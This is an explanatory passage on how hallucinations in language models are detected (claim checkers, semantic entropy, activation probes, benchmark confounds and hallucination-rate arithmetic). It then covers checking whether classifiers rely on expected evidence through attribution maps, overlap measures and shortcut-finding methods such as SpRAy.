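Claim checking needs a finished text and a source of evidence, such as a document the user supplied, an encyclopaedia or the web. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems such as SAFE and FActScore check claims. A language model splits the text into small claims that can each be true or false on their own. The system then searches for evidence about each claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it.

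The sentence "The company, founded in Leeds in 1998, employs 400 people and makes bicycle lamps" contains four claims, about the place, the year, the number of staff and the product. If the source confirms three of them but gives the year as 1989, the sentence is 75% supported, and the reader knows to correct the year.

Checking output in this much detail takes a lot of computation. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and language-model calls. At ten claims per sentence and three searches per claim, a 20-sentence answer would take 600 searches. That may be acceptable for a legal brief, but it is too slow to flag errors while a model is writing.

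A checker's verdicts can also be wrong. Obeso and colleagues built a checker in which Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the names, dates, citations and other entities in a text as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They tested it by inserting 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The checker found 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. In a separate sample of 50 entities, its labels matched a human annotator's 84% of the time.

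Some of the false alarms may come from the decision to count "insufficient information" as a hallucination. Under that rule, a true but obscure fact could count as an error because the search had not found it. A checker that treated missing evidence as support would instead accept invented claims that nobody has written about.

### Sampling several answers and measuring disagreement

When no source is available, a detector can compare several of a model's answers to the same question. The answers can differ because language models usually choose words partly at random. The simplest measure, *self-consistency*, is the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten answers agree, self-consistency is 70%.

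Comparing answers word for word would treat "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. The detector samples several answers to one question, and a second model groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The detector then calculates the *semantic entropy* of the clusters:

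H = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub>

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the share of the answers in cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. Suppose that a model gives ten answers to a question about where a scientist was born. Seven mean Vienna, two mean Graz and one means Linz. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Unlike self-consistency, semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the three answers other than Vienna were all Graz, the entropy would fall to 0.61 nats, but self-consistency would still be 70%.

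Suppose all ten answers give Vienna as the birthplace, but the scientist was born in Salzburg. There is one cluster with p = 1, so H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score zero. The method therefore cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, even with more samples.

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect *confabulations*, by which they mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They describe these as a subset of hallucinations. Marwala used the word more broadly, proposing it as a replacement for "hallucination" in general.

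A model could also score high entropy without making an error. For example, a request to name a river in France has many correct answers.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical work because it requires no retraining and can be used with different models. It could catch a drug dose that changes from one sampled answer to the next. But a low score does not confirm that the dose is right, since the model may have learned the wrong one.

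Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the second model may have to compare up to 45 pairs of answers. To avoid this, researchers have trained *semantic entropy probes*, which predict the entropy from the model's activations during a single answer. Obeso and colleagues report that these probes are competitive, but less accurate than sampling. Like sampling, they can miss false answers that the model gives consistently, because they are trained to predict disagreement between answers rather than falsehood.

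### Reading activations while the model writes

A probe can instead learn from statements labeled true or false. The developer collects text from a model, has a person or a claim checker label it, and records the model's activations for each part. The probe learns a weight for each activation. Once trained, it scores how likely text is to be false, using only activations that the model computes anyway. The "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are one reason to expect that activations contain information about whether text is false.

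Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find invented entities in long answers, where true and false details often occur in the same sentence. Their prompts asked for specific facts about scientific topics, famous people, citations and court cases. The checker described above labelled the answers, which gave about 25,000 training examples for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), the simplest version of the probe calculates

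p<sub>i</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>i</sub> + b)

where h<sub>i</sub> is the list of activations at token i in one layer near the end of the model, w and b are the learned weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity receives the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong, and averaging over the phrase would dilute the signal.

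They also tested a stronger version with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), small sets of parameters that they added to the model and trained together with the probe. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers (LongFact), long medical answers (HealthBench), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and mathematics problems (MATH). The last column gives the share of errors that the stronger probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of sound cases.

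| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The advantage was largest on long text, for which Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy, a method originally used on short answers. But on the smaller Llama model, uncertainty in the next-word probabilities detected wrong trivia answers slightly better than the simple probe did (0.94 against 0.92).

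The training data included neither HealthBench nor MATH. MATH problems have no distinct entities to check, so the result on MATH suggests that the probes learned something broader than how to spot made-up names. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

Even the better probe would produce many false alarms. If a long answer contains 100 entities and ten are invented, at these rates it would flag about seven of the invented entities and nine of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for deployment. They also tried stopping Llama-3.3-70B and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring raised that percentage,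 but when it reduced errors meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

An entity probe is also not designed to find false relations between real entities, such as the claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin. Nor is it designed to find a summary that contradicts its source document, because the checker compared entities with the web and not with a document in the prompt.

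Probes trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues infer that the probes mostly capture signs of factual accuracy common to all the models. An open model could therefore monitor the text of a closed one. But a model can also pick up much of the signal just by reading the text, so a probe may depend partly on how invented details tend to look, rather than on any record of uncertainty in the model that wrote them.

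*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) also uses a probe on long text. The probe needs only one answer, which avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling. Developers can use probe readings in training as well as in monitoring, but the readings may not stay reliable after they have been used in training.

### A signal that lies mostly in one direction

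Many researchers have designed more elaborate probes. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined whether the added complexity helps. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prepared examples of factual and hallucinated responses from three datasets, and recorded the activations at the last token. If μ<sub>0</sub> is the average for factual examples and μ<sub>1</sub> the average for hallucinated ones, the *mean shift* is

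δ = μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>

This is a direction in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Using only each example's position along it gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while a linear classifier that used all the dimensions reached 0.928. The single direction therefore provided 78% of the performance above chance, calculated as (0.834 − 0.5) ÷ (0.928 − 0.5).

The rest was mostly careful fitting. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs did better. A small neural network trained on the same activations scored within 0.002 of it, so there was little sign of a pattern that a linear boundary would miss.

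When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. That drop is almost guaranteed for a linear classifier. Removing δ makes the two groups' averages equal, which leaves a standard one no basis for choosing one direction over another. The 0.834 is better evidence that the signal is simple.

An intervention on Qwen2.5-7B gave more persuasive evidence that the direction affects the model's output. Strengthening δ in the model's activations made its choices on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, less truthful, and removing δ made them more truthful.

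The directions from different datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.12 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones), so the result does not establish a universal direction for falsehood. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination occupy different directions, and that a developer would have to recalibrate a probe for each new use.

On prepared examples from TruthfulQA, the best single-layer probe tested for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-shift direction from those examples scored 0.477, about the same as guessing, on 817 answers that the model had written itself. A detector in a product would have to work on model-written text.

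### How much of the reported progress is real

Prepared examples can also reveal the label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B for all of them and eleven other open models for a smaller selection. They report that four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put the correct answer in the prompt alongside a false one. A detector could then do well by picking up differences in wording rather than signs of the model's uncertainty.

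To measure this, they built a control called TxtEmb, which only compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Two of the methods that examine activations scored 1.00 on HaluEval, but this is less impressive given that TxtEmb scored almost as well.

TxtEmb uses the reference answer directly, so its success shows that a detector could exploit that answer, not that every detector did. Many detectors scored close to 0.5 on HaluEval despite the giveaway. Hussain and Kantarcioglu have more direct evidence about DRIFT, their own probe, which measures how activations change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format and 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

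Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of embedded answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, both scored about 0.91 on HaluBench for Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. SelfCheckGPT, which measures contradictions among ten sampled answers, averaged only 0.56. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes can detect a real signal. But their own control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so differences in wording probably account for part of the probes' scores there too.

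RAGTruth tests whether an answer is faithful to the passages that a search system supplied. DRIFT scored 0.47 on it and SAPLMA scored 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none significantly exceeded chance. However, their results table lists 0.78 for a method based on how activations vary across ten samples, and 0.39 for another method. If the 0.78 is correct, it is a substantial success, so the claim that every method failed is unreliable. The evidence that the leading probes failed is clearer, although the sample contained only 500 answers.

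These results do not directly contradict those of Obeso and colleagues, whose entity probes were not among the 22 methods. They trained and tested their probes on text that models had written freely, without a correct answer in the prompt. The probes were also meant to detect statements that conflict with facts about the world, whereas RAGTruth concerns statements that conflict with supplied passages. The criticism applies more to the prepared examples used by Lee and colleagues, who showed that response length could not explain their scores but acknowledge that other confounding differences remain possible.

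In *PARALLAX*, probes still needed less computation than SelfCheckGPT. Once the activations had been extracted, SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds per prompt and DRIFT took 1.2 seconds, whereas SelfCheckGPT had to run the language model ten more times. A fast detector is of little use if it fails on the relevant kind of text, so a developer would need to test it on answers from the intended application.

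### When a spurious correlation makes the error confident

Sampling methods miss errors that a model makes consistently, and spurious correlations can cause them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using invented people so that they could control what a model could learn. They generated 20,000 profiles, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small language models on descriptions of the first 10,000 people, with 50 different wordings per person. For half of these people, they also trained the models on 30 question-answer pairs per person.

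Wang and colleagues tied surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. Each person received the attribute assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise received one drawn at random from all the possible values. Suppose the surname Howell is assigned the birthplace Camden. At ρ = 0, the surname is unrelated to birthplace, so a model can only learn each Howell's birthplace individually. At ρ = 0.9, slightly more than 90% of Howells were born in Camden, because a few of the random draws also give Camden.

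In one study, researchers tested detectors by asking a language model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of invented people. They invented each person by changing the middle name in a real profile, so Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Ruth Howell. The invented person has no birthplace, so any city the model names is a hallucinated element. The detectors included measures of uncertainty in the model's word probabilities, a score based on its attention patterns, and linear probes.

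Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0. As ρ rose, their AUROC fell sharply, and most no longer performed acceptably at 0.9. The models increasingly gave invented people the city assigned to their surname. This explains why the confidence measures failed, since a model that answers "Camden" based on the surname can be as confident about Gracie Ruth as about Gracie Tessa. The probes also weakened, so the activations did not reliably distinguish recall of an individual from a guess based on the surname.

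The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text. It also happened with a correlation in style. As they linked the wording of a question more strongly to a person's profession, the AUROC of *perplexity*, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell sharply from nearly 1.0.

#### Refusal training weakens too

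A developer might try to prevent these errors by training the model to decline to answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unfamiliar people to the training data, with "I don't know" as the correct response. They then measured how often the model answered correctly about people it had learned about and how often it declined to answer about people it had not, using separate sets of 5,000 people. The unfamiliar names followed the same distribution as the familiar ones, so the model could not use an unusual name as a cue to refuse.

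Both measures fell as ρ rose. The models invented more answers about people who were not in their training data and also recalled fewer facts about the people who were. This is worse than the usual trade-off, in which a model that declines less often answers more questions correctly. Increasing the size of the model from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve the problem.

The result is consistent with the finding that a familiar name can suppress refusal, although Wang and colleagues did not look for the features responsible. It also complements Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays, which follow no pattern, whereas the surname experiment does have a pattern and the model's guess looks like knowledge.

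#### Why confidence cannot separate the cases

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical account, using a much simpler model that predicts +1 or −1 for points on a sphere. In one part of the sphere, the correlation region, a point's location predicts its label 99% of the time. Elsewhere the labels are random, and a model can only memorise them. The detector flags a prediction f(x) as a hallucination if its size |f(x)| is below a threshold τ.

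Where the usual label is +1, the average label is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

A model that generalises well learns to predict about 0.98 throughout that area, including at points it has never seen, so any threshold below 0.98 will let those predictions through. A model that only memorised its training points would be easy to check, because its output would be close to zero everywhere else, but it would be useless for new cases. The proof covers an idealised class of models that approximates very wide neural networks, so it supports the experiments but does not prove that every detector must fail on a real language model.

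#### Checks on GPT-5 and open models

Nobody can set ρ in a finished commercial model. Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate which associations a model was likely to have learned. They took questions from SimpleQA, ran each model ten times on every question and kept the most common answer. They then measured how often the entities in the question and in the answer appear in the same articles:

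J = number of articles that mention both ÷ number of articles that mention either

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. That answer fits a typical computer scientist better than it fits Adve. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the correct one.

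Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by overlap. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, which they could reach only through the companies' interfaces, they measured each model's reported confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 and the agreement among its ten answers. Both increased with overlap. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because facts about entities that often appear together may also be well documented, and a model is more likely to be right about such facts.

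Wang and colleagues could run the full set of detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. All of the detectors became less accurate as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. A higher share of correct answers would not by itself explain the decline, because accuracy here measures how well the detectors separated wrong answers from right ones. Other differences between the groups might explain it, because the researchers could not change the overlap while keeping everything else the same.

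If a spurious correlation causes an error, a reader can still check the claim against a source. A search for the society that elected Adve would find the right one no matter how confident the model was.

### Current hallucination rates and what they measure

Benchmarks that compare wrong answers with refusals give some idea of how often current models hallucinate when they are asked for facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its hallucination rate is

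wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate describes what the model does when it does not have the full answer. A low rate means that in those cases the model usually declines or gives a partial answer.

In the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

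Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (68 − 46). It gave no correct answer to 32% of questions, so its hallucination rate was about 69% (22 ÷ 32). Reading this rate as the chance of an error would overstate the model's errors on this test by a factor of about three.

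The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but made far fewer errors. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

A lower hallucination rate does not guarantee fewer errors. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 60% gives wrong answers to 3% of questions (60% of the remaining 5%), while a model that answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 10% gives wrong answers to 6% (10% of the remaining 60%). A program that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero.

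The share of wrong answers on the test differs from the chance of meeting an error in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. People ask many questions that are easier than the test's, but they also ask for summaries, plans and long explanations, where one response can contain dozens of claims. If each of 30 claims had an independent 2% chance of being false, the response would have a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

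## Comparing an explanation with the expected reasons

A classifier can give a correct answer based on irrelevant evidence, such as a hospital's metal token on a chest X-ray. Checking the answer against a source cannot reveal this fault, but a reviewer can look for it by comparing the evidence the classifier relied on with the expected reasons.

### The steps of the check

1. Record the expected reasons for each case as a region of an image, a passage of text or a stretch of a recording.
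2. Compute an explanation of the model's output for the same case, usually an attribution map.
3. Score the overlap between the two.
4. Compare the score with the one a random map would get.
5. Repeat the comparison for many cases and average the scores.

Recording the expected reasons can take a lot of expert time, but existing annotations sometimes supply them. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan reused boxes that people had drawn around the objects in photographs. For pictures of faces, they built a region around the mouth from points that annotators had marked on it, and for handwritten digits they used the white pixels of the digit. *ERASER* (2019) collects language tasks in which annotators marked the snippets of text that support each answer.

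There are several ways to compute an attribution map. The simplest, Vanilla Gradients, measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM works from the activations in a late layer and gives a smoother, coarser map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the maps of the horse classifier, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If neuron j has relevance R<sub>j</sub>, and z<sub>ij</sub> is the amount that neuron i contributed to it, then neuron i receives

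R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> R<sub>j</sub> × (z<sub>ij</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>kj</sub>)

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8 and got three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

Comparing a map with the expected reasons is informative only if the map is faithful to the model, and some maps are not. A faithful map can still match the expected reasons poorly, as the horse classifier's map did.

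### Measures of overlap

Let H be the set of pixels in the expected region, and let S be the set of pixels that the map marks as important once a threshold has turned its scores into yes or no. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area the two sets share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |H ∩ S| ÷ |H ∪ S|

It ranges from 0 for separate regions to 1 for identical ones. The *pointing game* (PG) looks only at the pixel with the highest score:

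PG = 1 if that pixel lies in H, and 0 if it does not

The share of relevance inside the expected region needs no threshold, because it uses the scores R<sub>p</sub> themselves:

share = Σ<sub>p in H</sub> R<sub>p</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>all p</sub> R<sub>p</sub>

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls a measure of this kind relevance mass accuracy. Some methods also give negative scores to evidence against the label, so a reviewer has to decide how to count these scores before computing the share.

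For text, the usual measure is *token-level F1*. If E is the set of tokens that the explanation selects and H is the set that people marked, then

precision = |E ∩ H| ÷ |E|

recall = |E ∩ H| ÷ |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks ten words of a film review as the reason for calling it negative. The explanation selects eight words, six of which the annotator also marked. Precision is 6/8 (0.75), recall is 6/10 (0.60), and F1 is 0.67.

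Agreement with the marked text can vary widely between models that do about equally well on the task. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results for MultiRC, a reading comprehension test. A model trained on the marked passages scored 67.4 on the task and 45.0 for agreement with the marked text, measured by token-level F1 (both out of 100). A version that was not trained on the marked passages scored 65.2 on the task but only 20.9 for F1, with wide variation between training runs. Agreement scores also depend on the measure used. On film reviews, an older method scored 92.0 on the task and 32.2 for token-level F1, but only 1.2 on a stricter measure that counts whole passages instead of single words.

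A score also means little until the reviewer knows what a random map would get. If the expected region covers 30% of the image, a random map will put about 30% of its relevance there, and its brightest pixel will fall there about 30% of the time. For IoU, chance depends on the size of both regions. If the map marks a fraction s of the image and the expected region covers a fraction h, a random map gets roughly

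sh ÷ (s + h − sh)

### A worked example: the chest X-ray

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia". A radiologist has recorded the lungs as the expected region. They cover 30% of the image and receive 35% of the relevance. A hospital marker in one corner covers 2% of the image and receives 50% of the relevance, including the brightest pixel. The remaining 15% is spread over the rest of the image.

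IoU and F1 need a threshold, so suppose the reviewer keeps the brightest 10% of the pixels. These cover the whole marker (2% of the image) and the brightest parts of the lungs (8%). The kept pixels and the lungs overlap in 8% of the image and together cover 32%, so IoU is 0.25.

The table compares this classifier with a random map that also marks 10% of the image, and with a sound classifier that relies only on a cloudy patch in the left lung. The patch covers 3% of the image. F1 normally applies to text, but the formula also works for pixels.

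| Score | Classifier that relies on the marker | Random map | Classifier that relies on the cloudy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevance in the lungs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pointing game | 0 | 0.30 on average | 1 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The first classifier places 35% of its relevance on the lungs, close to the 30% expected by chance, so it hardly favours them. This share doesn't show where the other 65% falls. It could be spread thinly over the ribs, shoulders and background, which would suggest a noisy map rather than a shortcut.

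The pointing game detects the fault in this image, but the result depends on a single pixel. If one spot in the lungs had been slightly brighter than the marker, the score would have been 1, even though the map would have been almost the same.

IoU ranks the classifier that relies on the marker above the sound one, and gives it three times the chance score. After thresholding, a marker pixel with enormous relevance counts the same as a faint lung pixel, and the sound classifier scores lower because it doesn't rely on healthy lung tissue. If the threshold kept only the brightest 2% of pixels, only the marker would remain, and IoU would fall from 0.25 to 0. F1 has the same problem, because for any one image it equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU) and so always ranks two maps in the same order as IoU.

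A reviewer who suspects that the model relies on the marker can score the marker directly. The marker receives 50% of the relevance in 2% of the area, which is 25 times its proportional share, compared with about 1.2 times for the lungs. This score shows where the map concentrates relevance, but someone has to think of checking the marker or look at the map first.

Averaging over many X-rays can also hide differences between them. An average share of 0.35 over 100 images could mean that every image scored about 0.35, or that 35 images had all of their relevance in the lungs and 65 had none. The second pattern might occur if the classifier used the lungs only when there was no marker. A reviewer would need to see the spread of the scores to tell the two patterns apart.

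None of the four measures can detect a shortcut inside the expected region. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and a classifier could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. If the tube lies across the lung, all the relevance could fall where the radiologist said it should.

### Explanation alignment in image classifiers

Bang and colleagues call the average overlap across a dataset *explanation alignment* and report it alongside accuracy. They computed it with IoU and the pointing game, starting with cases where they knew the shortcut.

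In one of these, they added a coloured square to the corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures in which the colour matched the digit, such as red for every 0 and orange for every 1, and another on pictures with random colours. The last two columns give pointing game results for the digit on pictures with matching colours and for the square on pictures with random colours.

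| Training pictures | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Brightest pixel on the digit | Brightest pixel on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |

A developer with only the matching pictures would have chosen the worse network, because it was slightly more accurate on them. The pointing game score for the digit distinguishes the two networks without a second set of pictures. The square covers 25 of 784 pixels, about 3% of the image, so its score of 93.7% is far above chance. A digit usually covers more than a tenth of the image, so its score of 4.8% is below chance.

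The other case used face photographs from the CelebA collection. In the training pictures, black hair was strongly linked with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. A classifier trained on them recognised smiles with 93.6% accuracy on test pictures with a weaker version of the same link, but 66.2% on a balanced set. On the two rare combinations of hair and expression, it was only 15% and 47% accurate. The brightest pixel of its map was never on the mouth, compared with 26.3% of cases for a classifier trained on balanced pictures.

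The contrast between 0% and 26.3% is informative, but 26.3% alone would be hard to interpret. The sound classifier's maps also covered the cheeks and eyes, which change when a person smiles, so the figure does not necessarily mean that the classifier usually relied on the wrong evidence.

Bang and colleagues then scored the alignment of 195 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet, using the boxes around the objects as the expected regions. The models had between 1 million and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points. Some accurate models had low alignment, and some well-aligned models were inaccurate. Bang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate model may use the right object in the wrong way, for instance by recognising apples only by their red colour.

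The absolute scores depended heavily on how the researchers computed the maps. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the models. Transformers, which process an image in square patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, which scan it with small filters. But Vanilla Gradients tends to produce blocky maps for transformers, so the gap may come from the method rather than the models' reasons. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also reports scores that depend on the method. In one comparison on correctly answered questions, the average score for how well the highest-ranked pixels matched the expected region was 0.72 with LRP and 0.53 with integrated gradients, another common method.

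A threshold such as "IoU must exceed 0.3" therefore makes no sense unless it specifies the method and type of model. Rankings were more stable, with IoU and the pointing game putting the 195 models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders).

Higher alignment did not predict how well a model could learn a new task from one example per category. This counts against the idea that models with the expected reasons generally perform better on new data. However, the new task used CIFAR-100, whose tiny pictures mostly show a single object, so relying on the background may have done little harm.

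### Coughs in "happy" speech

The same check works for sound, with stretches of time instead of regions of an image. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) cut each recording into 0.1-second segments. They made about 3,000 altered copies, each with different segments replaced by silence or noise, and recorded how the classifier's score changed. They then used a simpler model to estimate how much each segment mattered.

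They scored the result with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random segment inside the expected stretch received a higher importance than a random segment outside it. The chance level is 0.5 regardless of the stretch's length, which makes AUROC easier to interpret than IoU. Every explanation method they tried scored almost 1 for a classifier that detected the word "little".

They then planted a shortcut in a collection of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random point in only the "happy" recordings. The classifier's AUROC for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which would look like an improvement to anyone judging by performance alone. The explanations ranked the segments with coughs above the rest with an average AUROC of 0.92.

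For one of these recordings, a classifier trained on the original speech instead gave most importance to the word "great", less to "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful", and some to the cough. Bolaños and colleagues think the cough received some importance because the training data contained few coughs. A little importance on an irrelevant sound therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned a shortcut.

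The experiment scored the explanations against a known wrong reason, not against the expected ones. People can say whether a speaker sounds happy, but they often can't say exactly which moments they based that on. A developer who did not know about the coughs would have to listen to the segments the explanation ranked highest. A cough in one recording after another would be obvious, but a faint hum throughout every "happy" recording would be harder to find this way because no segment would stand out.

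### When nobody has listed the expected reasons

Developers often have no list of expected reasons and no particular wrong reason they suspect the model of using. They can still look for patterns in what the model relies on and ask people to judge only those patterns.

#### Clustering attribution maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced, groups similar attribution maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It works as follows:

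1. Compute an LRP map for every picture that is relevant to one label, such as "horse".
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, which makes them easier to compare.
3. Group the maps with spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find well-separated groups, and show these to a person.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar maps. The eigenvalues are numbers calculated from these links that describe how easily the network splits into separate groups. If the network has four nearly separate groups, four eigenvalues will be close to zero and the next will be much larger. For example, a list that begins 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.45 would suggest four groups.

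SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two relied on the photographer's tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy probably separated these two because the tag ends up in a different place when pictures of different shapes are shrunk to the same size.

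The method also found a fault in the neural network, although the network had relied sensibly on the horse and rider. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through maps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this. They confirmed that the padding mattered by changing it, which strongly changed the network's output.

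Because SpRAy compares maps position by position, it works best for shortcuts that stay in one place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, tested it on a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. Clustering the input maps revealed a black circle they had added around the picture to imitate the view through a microscope. It did not reveal the rulers that doctors had placed beside some lesions, because these appear at different positions and angles. The rulers did form a group when the researchers clustered the relevance of the network's internal neurons instead of pixels.

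A very common shortcut may also fail to stand out. Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into images of the digestive tract and static noise into heart recordings. These shortcuts did not always appear as outliers, because when a classifier relies on a shortcut most of the time, using it is normal. To find such shortcuts, a reviewer has to examine typical groups as well as unusual ones.

Later work has made this kind of analysis easier to run on large collections. *Finding and removing Clever Hans* builds on SpRAy to identify which classes contain artefacts. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) provides three connected programs that compute the maps, cluster them and display the groups. But a person still has to decide whether each group makes sense. Steinmann and colleagues point out that many methods for finding shortcuts depend on human judgement,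 and that people are often reluctant to check large numbers of examples.

#### Proposing shortcuts in words and testing them

A cluster shows which parts of the input a model used, and a person must work out what the cluster means. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead starts with patterns described in words. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It also writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can count every occurrence.

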